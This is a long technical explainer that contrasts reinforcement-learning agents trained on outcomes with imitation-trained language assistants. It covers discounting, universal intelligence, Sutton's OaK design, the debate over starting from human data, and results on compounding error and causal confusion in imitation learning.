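# Open-ended general agents and how they would differ from imitation-trained assistants

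## What separates an agent trained on outcomes from an assistant trained on human behaviour?

An open-ended general agent is an AI system that would get its abilities mainly from the results of its own actions, and would keep improving over long periods and across many kinds of work. It is more a research aim than an existing product. Researchers usually explain it by contrast with the imitation-trained assistant, a language model whose abilities come mainly from predicting text that people wrote and copying examples of good answers. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), said in an interview (Patel's *Richard Sutton*) that a language model learns from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", while an agent learns by acting and seeing what happens.

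In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to dwarf learning from human data. The leading systems of 2026 already use both, so the contrast is between two sources of ability that a single system can combine.

### The agent loop

Suppose a shopkeeper hands a small online shop to an agent and asks it to raise the yearly profit. Each morning the agent receives an observation of new orders, stock levels, advertising costs and customers' messages. It then chooses an action, such as changing a price, reordering mugs or leaving everything alone. Customers, suppliers and competitors react. The next morning the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that in this case is the previous day's profit in dollars.

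The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action. In current systems the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training changes those probabilities. For example, the network might give 80% to leaving the price of a mug alone and 20% to cutting it.

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook in the field, defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot change at will (chapter 3, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). For the shop, that includes the customers and the bookkeeping that turns a day's sales into a reward. The bookkeeping is part of the environment even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because it defines the agent's task.

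Sutton and Barto also warn that a reward should express what the designer wants and leave open how to get it. In their example, a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. A shop agent rewarded for each order could likewise sell everything below cost.

One good Tuesday is not the aim, so the agent needs a way to add up rewards over time. The usual sum is the discounted return:

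$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next day's profit counts. Without discounting, a shop that earned one dollar a day forever would have an infinite total, and plans with infinite totals can't be ranked against each other. With $\gamma$ below 1, the shop's total is $1/(1-\gamma)$ dollars.

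The choice of discount factor $\gamma$ matters a great deal for a yearly goal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) calculate that, with $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 steps away. Such an agent plans about 20 steps ahead, which is less than three weeks if each step is a day.

Suppose the shop agent can pay $300 for better product photographs, which would add $5 a day over the last 300 days of the year, or $1,500 in total. Discounted at 0.95 a day, that income is worth less than $4 on the day of the decision, so the agent turns the photographs down. For the agent to account for the whole year, the shopkeeper would need a discount rate of about 0.997, or could treat the year as one episode of 365 steps and add up the profits without any discount.

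### How an assistant is made

An assistant, by contrast, starts with text. In pre-training, developers adjust a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The Kimi Team pre-trained its model *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists code, images, audio and video alongside web documents in the model's pre-training data.

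Predicting the next token in human writing is imitation. In terms of the agent loop, the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action the writer took. A network that can predict how a shopkeeper would answer an angry customer can also write the answer, by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

A pre-trained network continues whatever text it is given, in any style, which makes it a poor assistant. So developers fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. Fine-tuning uses the same training method as pre-training, but on different data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a small open model for mathematics and web search, describes this stage as establishing the model's "response modes". The model's skill at mathematics and code grew later, during reinforcement learning.

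Developers next tune the assistant on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

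This last stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the assistant tries things, gets a score and changes. But the score is a guess about what a person would approve of. If the shopkeeper asks for a pricing plan, a rater can judge whether it looks sensible without anyone running the shop on it for a year. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and contrast it with grounded reward, which comes from consequences in the environment. People can give grounded reward too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that they liked it, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is prejudging.

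### The two objectives

The difference becomes exact in the quantities that the two kinds of training push upwards. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ for the probability that a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after history $h$. Imitation raises the likelihood of recorded actions:

$$J_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a) \sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\right]$$

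where $D$ is the collection of records. Training on outcomes raises the expected return of the agent's own actions:

$$J_{\text{outcome}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

The first formula favours a policy that gives high probability to whatever the person did next. It contains no reward, so shrewd and foolish decisions in the records count equally. The second formula doesn't use records of human behaviour. It favours actions that lead to more reward, including ones nobody has ever tried, and it averages over the situations that the agent's own behaviour brings about.

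The policy that best imitates people can differ from the one that earns the most. Suppose the records cover 100 shopkeepers in the same slow week of January, of whom 70 cut their prices and 30 held them. The policy that best imitates them cuts prices with a probability of 70%. If cutting earns $1,000 that week and holding earns $1,200, the imitator averages $1,060, while the policy with the highest return always holds and earns $1,200.

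But the agent has to find that out first, which costs money. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle with another that explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up only at cycle 640. If the first agent copied competent shopkeepers, the second learned from results alone, and each cycle is a day, the first is still ahead after one year but behind after two.

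That arithmetic makes the exploring agent look better than it is, since 80 days of mistakes would put many small shops out of business. This is one reason to begin with imitation and train on outcomes afterwards. Patel offered Sutton another reason, that trial and error can build on a model that already gets some answers right, but Sutton did not accept it.

### Leading systems do both

Developers routinely add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model tries to solve a mathematics problem or repair software, the program compares the answer or runs the tests, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training after the pre-training stage, that demonstrations teach form, preference tuning teaches taste, and program-checked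 rewards teach judgment.

Three models from 2026 each learned partly by imitation and partly from experience. *Kimi K3* (2026), an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) was pre-trained on text and images together, fine-tuned without images, then trained with reinforcement learning on both. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 model, OpenAI credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

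The kind of reward a task gets depends mostly on whether anyone can score it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in that model's reinforcement-learning data had an unambiguous check, so training did not need a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used a reward model for open-ended quality, where no such check exists. It excluded agentic prompts from that stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complicated constraints.

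Neither method fits the shop well. No program can verify in advance that a pricing plan will raise the year's profit, and a reward model can only estimate whether it will. The profit is a grounded reward, but it arrives slowly, and a cold summer or a rival's closure can affect it as much as the agent's actions do. A hybrid can therefore go through a lot of reinforcement learning without ever learning from an outcome like the shop's annual profit.

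### Five ways in which systems differ

"Trained on outcomes" and "trained on human behaviour" bundle together several differences that are worth keeping apart.

| Way of differing | One end | The other end | The other end, in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the learning signal | Human text, demonstrations and preferences | Measured consequences of the agent's own actions | The profit that followed each decision |
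| When learning happens | In a training phase that ends before release | Throughout use | A failed sale in March changes the policy in April |
| Length of goal | The current reply | Months or years | Spending in January that pays off in December |
| Breadth of domains | One game or trade | Almost any kind of task | Pricing, photography, tax returns and packing |
| Who sets the tasks | People write each task and its test | The system finds its own | The agent notices that it is weak on customs rules, and practises |

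A system's training signal and the breadth of its domain can vary independently. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game program, learned only from the results of games against itself and, as Silver and Sutton recount, found new strategies in chess and Go. But its domain was narrow, and people had chosen the games and fixed the rules. An early chatbot covered a huge range of subjects but learned from human text.

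Assistants have moved furthest on length of goal. Silver and Sutton described language models as working in short episodes and carrying little or nothing from one to the next. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, describes an assistant that can run ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Long work does not by itself move a system along the second row, because a model can adjust within a task by reading its own notes and mistakes without any change to its network.

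"Open-ended", in the last row, describes a process that keeps producing tasks or behaviours that are both new and learnable. Even an agent that learns entirely from outcomes is not open-ended if its tasks run out when its designers stop writing them.

Being an agent doesn't depend on any of the five either. An agent observes, acts and sees what follows, and an assistant with a web browser and a command line does all of that, however it was trained. Imitation alone can produce a capable agent, and training on outcomes can improve it further. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning in that step. The result had the best average on seven tests of agentic work among models up to that size that had open training data and were built on Qwen3 or something older. In a separate experiment with a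 smaller model, adding reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning beat the team's best single-stage version.

An agent can also be trained to imitate another AI. Verma devotes a chapter to turning recorded runs by Anthropic's Claude into training examples for a web agent. If Claude learned a technique by trial and error, the new agent can learn it by copying Claude, even though the technique may not appear in any human record.

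### What "general" means

Breadth needs a firmer definition than "many kinds of work", and the best-known attempt at one is Legg and Hutter's. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, looked for what these had in common and arrived at a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

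The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$, written $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is calculated from $V_\mu^\pi$, the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment $\mu$, for every $\mu$ in $E$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter used this limit instead of a discount rate because they did not want to fix a horizon in advance. For any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but far too short for chess.

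The remaining term sets the weights. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

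Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess machine, scores very low under this measure because it collects a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, since that learner gains at least a little almost everywhere.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to approximate the measure to get a usable test. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters to anyone who wants an agent for practical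 work, because an online shop takes a very long program to describe and so gets almost no weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score.

Despite these objections, the definition's basic form still holds. It treats generality as total performance over many environments, including ones the agent has never encountered. A policy copied from human records scores the same as one learned from scratch if both collect the same reward. But $V_\mu^\pi$ counts reward from the first step, including any lost to early mistakes, so copied skill helps immediately in environments that resemble the records. In other environments, the score depends on how fast the agent can learn after it arrives.

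## What do the advocates of learning from experience propose, and who disagrees?

The best-known case for learning from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Silver and Sutton published in April 2025. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, is known for his work on the game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human data. Developers had already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon would, and existing text can't contain theorems and inventions that nobody has come up with yet. An agent that learns by acting makes its own data, which get harder and more useful as the agent improves.

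### Four properties

Silver and Sutton describe four properties of the agents they want and repeatedly use three imagined examples: a health agent, a language tutor and a science agent.

Such an agent would learn from a long stream of experience and keep what it learns from one month to the next. The health agent would read a user's sleep, activity and diet data from wearable devices and change its advice as trends appeared. The tutor would follow a learner for years. A long stream also lets an agent take a step that looks bad at first but helps later, such as recommending a harder exercise plan that might leave the user tired for two weeks but fitter by the summer.

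The agent's actions and observations would be grounded, meaning it would deal with the world directly as well as through conversation. It might run code or operate a computer through the same screen a person uses. The science agent could read environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Its rewards would be grounded too. The health agent's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. The tutor's might be exam results, and a science agent looking for a stronger material could use measured tensile strength. Silver and Sutton argue that a rater who scores advice before anyone has tried it limits how good the agent can become, because the agent gets no reward for a good strategy that the rater doesn't appreciate.

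But users want different things, so a single fixed reward signal would not suit them all. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the choice of signals to match, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton also offer this adjustment as a safety measure.

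Finally, the agent's planning would not have to follow human thought. Silver and Sutton say that an agent trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each way of reasoning by testing ideas against the world. An agent could do the same with a world model. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the health agent would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

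The history of physics is good evidence for grounding but rather weak evidence that an agent should think in some non-human way. The people who replaced Newtonian mechanics needed experiments, but they reasoned in human language and mathematics.

### Is reward enough?

The advocates' confidence in reward goes back to *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. The paper argues that intelligence, with all its component abilities, could come from maximising one reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with other squirrels. If this is right, designers don't need to make memory or vision separate goals, because an agent that needs them to maximise its reward would develop them.

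The main objection is that this describes what a very successful learner would end up with, but not how it would get there. The shop agent receives one profit figure a day, or 365 a year. It's hard to see how it could learn customs rules, photography and its customers' tastes from those figures.

Patel asked Sutton how an agent could pick up everything a new employee absorbs on the job. Sutton replied that the agent learns from all its observations, and that reward is a small but crucial part of them. Most of its knowledge would be in a model of what leads to what, which it would correct whenever a prediction failed. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the thesis more modest, because the agent would learn mostly from checking its predictions, with reward setting the goal.

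Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised a different objection in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), arguing that a single number is a poor and possibly dangerous way to represent conflicting aims. Silver and Sutton partly concede this in their 2025 proposal, accepting that pursuing one signal does not seem to produce a general AI that users can steer.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton argues that an agent should keep learning because its developers can't teach it everything beforehand. He bases this on the big world hypothesis, which he and Khurram Javed, another former student, published in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Faster computers don't close the gap, because they also make the world more complex. The world contains other agents,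 and two equally complex systems can't each hold a complete model of the other.

Suppose the shop agent can remember only one mug price, and the best price is $10 for half the year and $14 for the other half. An agent that settles on $12 and stops learning is off by $2 every day. One that keeps adjusting might be off by $4 for ten days after each change and right the rest of the time, for an average error of about 22 cents a day. A bigger agent could store both prices with their dates and never need to learn again, but under the big world hypothesis there are always more such details than any agent can store.

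In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea that the world has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. They treat the agent as a small computation that runs inside the environment. Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and that can carry out any computation. They also show that an agent pursuing what they call interactivity has to keep adapting.

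That last result is less surprising than it sounds because, in their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity by how much better an agent predicts than a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning is therefore bound to score badly, but this doesn't show whether it would also earn less in a shop.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* presents the hypothesis alongside a contrary view. In this view, as larger models solve more tasks, fewer internal descriptions of the world are consistent with all of those tasks. Training might then converge on the true description, and an agent trained in a rich enough simulation would work in reality without further learning.

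Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, told the two founders in the firm's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, and that it works well. Javed replied that engineers must have kept comparing the simulator with real roads and fixing it, so the people were doing the learning. He wants agents to build their own simulators and correct them from experience. His explanation implies that simulation can work where somebody pays for enough engineers, but it is unclear how many useful problems this covers.

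### OaK, step by step

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's design for an agent that would cope with a big world. The agent starts with no knowledge specific to any world and learns everything while it runs. Its core has four parts: a policy, a value function that predicts how well things will go, a perception component that sums up the current situation, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions.

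OaK adds a way for the agent to form its own concepts, in a cycle of five steps that Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists. In the online shop, they might go like this:

1. The agent constructs a feature, which is a signal computed from its observations. One might be "there are enough mugs for a month".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here, that means ordering mugs, chasing the supplier and stopping when the shelves are full.
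4. It learns a model of the option, for instance that restocking takes nine days and costs $400.
5. It plans with the model, and so places the order in November because December is busy.

The agent can now think of restocking as a single step instead of hundreds of emails and clicks. It can also build further features on this one, such as being ready for Christmas, and repeat the cycle without anyone telling it which concepts a shopkeeper needs.

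One danger is that the agent will fill the shelves at any price. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this by still counting the ordinary reward while the agent pursues the feature, so that triple rates for express freight weigh against the plan. The method did better than other kinds of subtask in a two-room gridworld, a small maze made of squares, and in a four-room maze with several subtasks and some randomness. The paper calls subtasks for attaining features arguably its most novel and most unproved idea, and some of the methods for controlling the planning did not yet exist.

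OaK also gives every weight in the network its own step size, which sets how far that weight moves after an error, and the agent learns these step sizes as it goes. This is meant to let some weights change quickly while others preserve old knowledge, since ordinary networks tend to forget earlier skills when they learn new ones. When Sutton presented the design in 2025, he thought several parts would be finished if continual deep learning worked, while others had many possible approaches but no specific proposal.

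Sutton told Sequoia that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, is one, because it learned its own model of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to systems that plan with abstractions they have discovered themselves, which is much easier to defend. OaK is supposed to provide this kind of planning.

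### What the advocates are building

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need a thorough reworking. The company eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as it runs, on only 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

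Javed says this is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton replies that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years. At that rate, the company would need an agent that runs on 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could do better, though neither he nor Sutton has shown such an agent.

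Oak Lab has published one early result, described in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. When a prediction is wrong, the standard training method attributes the error to all of a network's parameters, so the network partly learns noise. Sutton and Javed's method, NetworkIDBD, gives credit only to the signals that predict something. In their tests it learned the real pattern, while the noise kept the standard method from doing so. The tests covered one component, and in the interview Sutton still said the whole architecture would be implemented if everything went right.

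Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin say it would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. They sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." This is an investor's description of a goal, and it includes no evidence yet that the approach works.

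The aim is also more radical than that of Silver's own 2025 paper, in which he and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. One of their main examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

The two companies also disagree with each other about whether an agent should learn in an artificial world. Ineffable's superlearner is meant to learn "in a world built to teach it", according to Huang and Lin. Sutton thinks any world people build is tiny compared with the real one, and he calls synthetic data "a big mistake".

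### The case for starting from imitation

Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, accepts that most computing power will eventually go into learning from experience, but he disagrees about the starting point. Trial and error can reinforce a success only after one occurs, and a model that has read how people solve problems will sometimes succeed.

A simple calculation supports his view for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with ten possible actions at each step and only one of them right. An agent that acts at random finishes on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If imitation has taught the agent to choose correctly 80% of the time, it finishes about once in 87 attempts, since $0.8^{20} \approx 0.0115$. A thousand attempts then give it around a dozen successes to learn from. Partial rewards along the way would help the random agent a lot, but someone or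 something has to supply them.

Sutton replied to Patel that a starting belief has to be about something that can turn out true or false, and that a language model has no goal that would make one response right and another wrong. He said such a model predicts what a person would say and does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that they could have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a matter of computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

 

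Sutton's reply is too strong as an argument against hybrids, because a hybrid has a goal once developers add a reward, and the reward can then test the guesses it learned by imitation. Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that methods that scale with computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but always has been in practice, and speculated that researchers become attached to it.

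Advocates' favourite precedent is AlphaZero, which dropped the human games that AlphaGo had learned from and became stronger. But Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch, because even when both players are terrible, one of them wins, so there is something to learn from the very first game. An equally unskilled agent running a shop would just go bankrupt, with no successes to learn from.

The two also disagreed about how children learn. Patel argued that they learn a great deal by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small layer on top of prediction and trial-and-error learning, which people share with squirrels.

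Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the interview in October 2025 in a post called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He pointed out that a newborn zebra runs soon after birth and could not have learned to do so by twitching its muscles at random, because evolution had already provided most of the ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, he argued, so they use pre-training on human text as a crude substitute and apply reinforcement learning afterwards. In an interview with Patel later that month, Karpathy was also scathing about reinforcement learning as the laboratories practise it, because it uses one final score to judge every step of a long attempt, though he thought the earlier methods were worse.

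The leading laboratories have sided with Patel and Karpathy in practice. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra both combine training on human data with learning from experience, and no agent trained without human data has comparable breadth. This is strong evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence that nothing else could, because hardly anyone has spent comparable sums on the alternative. Javed told Sequoia that a new approach would have to perform worse before it performed better, and that the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

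### The claims in dispute

Javed also said something that shrinks the disagreement. Developers can do as much pre-training as they like, in his view, and the mistake is to stop the learning when people start using the model. Patel likewise thinks that agents will need to learn on the job. What remains is a handful of narrower claims, on which the advocates sometimes disagree among themselves:

- Human data is the best place to start. Patel and Karpathy think so, and Silver's company is betting against it. An agent that matched the hybrids across many kinds of work, with no human data and a similar budget, would show that they are wrong.
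- Today's networks can become continual learners. Patel sees no reason why not. Javed thinks that developers would have to train a new model from the beginning, because the network must learn its step sizes along with its knowledge.
- An agent's weights must change during use. Sutton and Javed insist on it. Huang suggested that shared skills could stay in the weights while notes and context take care of each user. The test is whether an assistant with frozen weights and good notes keeps improving in an unfamiliar job for as long as a person would.
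- A built world can teach an agent enough to act in the real one. Ineffable's plan depends on this to some degree, and Sutton and Javed deny it.

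## Does imitating people limit what a system can do?

Many advocates of learning from experience believe that a system trained to imitate people will never do much better than the people it copies. They have three separate arguments for this, some much stronger than others. First, an imitator's small mistakes may pile up over a long task. Second, records of what people did often leave out why they did it. Third, a copy may be no better than the original.

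### How small mistakes grow

Suppose an agent learns to run the online shop from the records of a shopkeeper who never ran out of mugs. One day the agent fails to reorder them. A week later the mugs have sold out, customers want refunds, and the records contain no example of what to do. The agent's next action is therefore likely to be bad too, and to lead to a situation even less like those in the records.

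Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of this problem, an imitator's expected cost can grow with the square of the task's length. The reasoning is short. Let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert gets into, the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers, and pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

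$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

If an imitator makes mistakes at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, its expected loss is at most the expert's plus $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, equivalent to wasting ten of the hundred steps. The imitator would probably do better than this, since it has only a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake, and even if every mistake is permanent, it loses about 4.9 steps on average. But the loss still grows faster than the length of the task, and doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

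A year's work in the shop would have far more steps than that. Fortunately there is a remedy, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner does the task itself and gets into situations of its own making, including bad ones.
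3. The expert looks at those situations and says what to do in each.
4. The learner trains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

In the shop, the shopkeeper would now explain how to deal with empty shelves. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches on its own, its expected cost is at most the expert's plus $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$ and an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 0.1 instead of 10. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant that does not grow with the length of the task.

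The comparison between 10 and 0.1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates apply to different situations. A learner that is wrong once in a thousand times on days when the expert runs the shop may be wrong more often on the messier days when it runs the shop itself. And if a single mistake can bankrupt the shop, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Still, Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros. The practical drawback is that an expert has to stay available throughout training and give advice on situations they might never have got into.

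DAgger trains a learner on situations that arise from its own behaviour, but a person still provides the right answers, and there is no reward. Compounding error is therefore a good reason to let an agent act during training, but it doesn't show that the agent has to learn from outcomes.

### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from fixed records can often avoid the quadratic growth, which many researchers had considered unavoidable for over a decade. Their learner uses the same log-probability objective as pre-training, instead of minimising the number of wrong actions.

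The proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. As long as the learner has made the same choices as the expert, it is in the same position and has earned the same reward. So its expected loss is at most $R$, the largest total reward possible, multiplied by the chance that the two disagree anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues show that this chance shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ increases, which leads to

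$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the gap in expected reward between the expert $\pi^*$ and the learner $\hat\pi$. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ is the small chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear explicitly, but if every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$, and the loss can grow in proportion to the length but not to its square.

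In the earlier example, suppose that 0.001 is the chance of disagreeing with the expert anywhere in the 100 steps, not at each one. The loss is then at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, the same as the figure for DAgger, without consulting the expert again. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, because they took the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues worked out how small the error becomes with a given number of demonstrations.

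Their result for plain imitation has conditions, however:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth comes back.
- The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.

People don't meet the last condition. In the slow January week described earlier, 70 shopkeepers cut their prices and 30 held them. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length when every step carries a reward. They also proved that asking the expert for more advice, as DAgger does, generally can't fix this. The growth is only linear if no single action makes much difference to the final result.

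Their experiments also suggest where trouble would appear in practice. They trained an expert network by reinforcement learning, then trained a blank network of the same design to copy it. Longer runs did not make the copy noticeably worse at controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game BeamRider, but they did make it worse at closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert having to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Real work is probably more like the bracket task, because a shopkeeper's days differ over a year.

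Compounding error is therefore mainly a matter of how many demonstrations an imitator needs and how well it can fit them. Developers can address both, so compounding error makes imitation more difficult more than it limits what imitation can achieve.

### What the records leave out

A learner also can't represent the expert's policy when the expert knew something that the records don't mention. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

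A model of these records predicts the expert perfectly well. Whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1, and the same goes for box 2. But now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Then it predicts with complete certainty that it will find the prize, because in the records that choice always meant that the prize was there. The real chance is one half:

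$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The "do" marks an action that the agent chose without knowing what the expert knows, so the action is not evidence of where the prize is. The model goes wrong because it treats its own guess as an expert's choice.

The same error can stop an agent from learning as it acts. Ortega and colleagues imagine five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which is best starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. It should now lower the chance that machine 3 is the best to about 8%. But if it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it raises that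 chance to 33% and becomes more likely to play machine 3 again.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The imitator that made this mistake got stuck on a bad machine in two of its three runs, while the one that treated its actions as its own choices had mostly settled on the best machine by the end of each run. Six short runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the calculation explains why the first imitator gets stuck.

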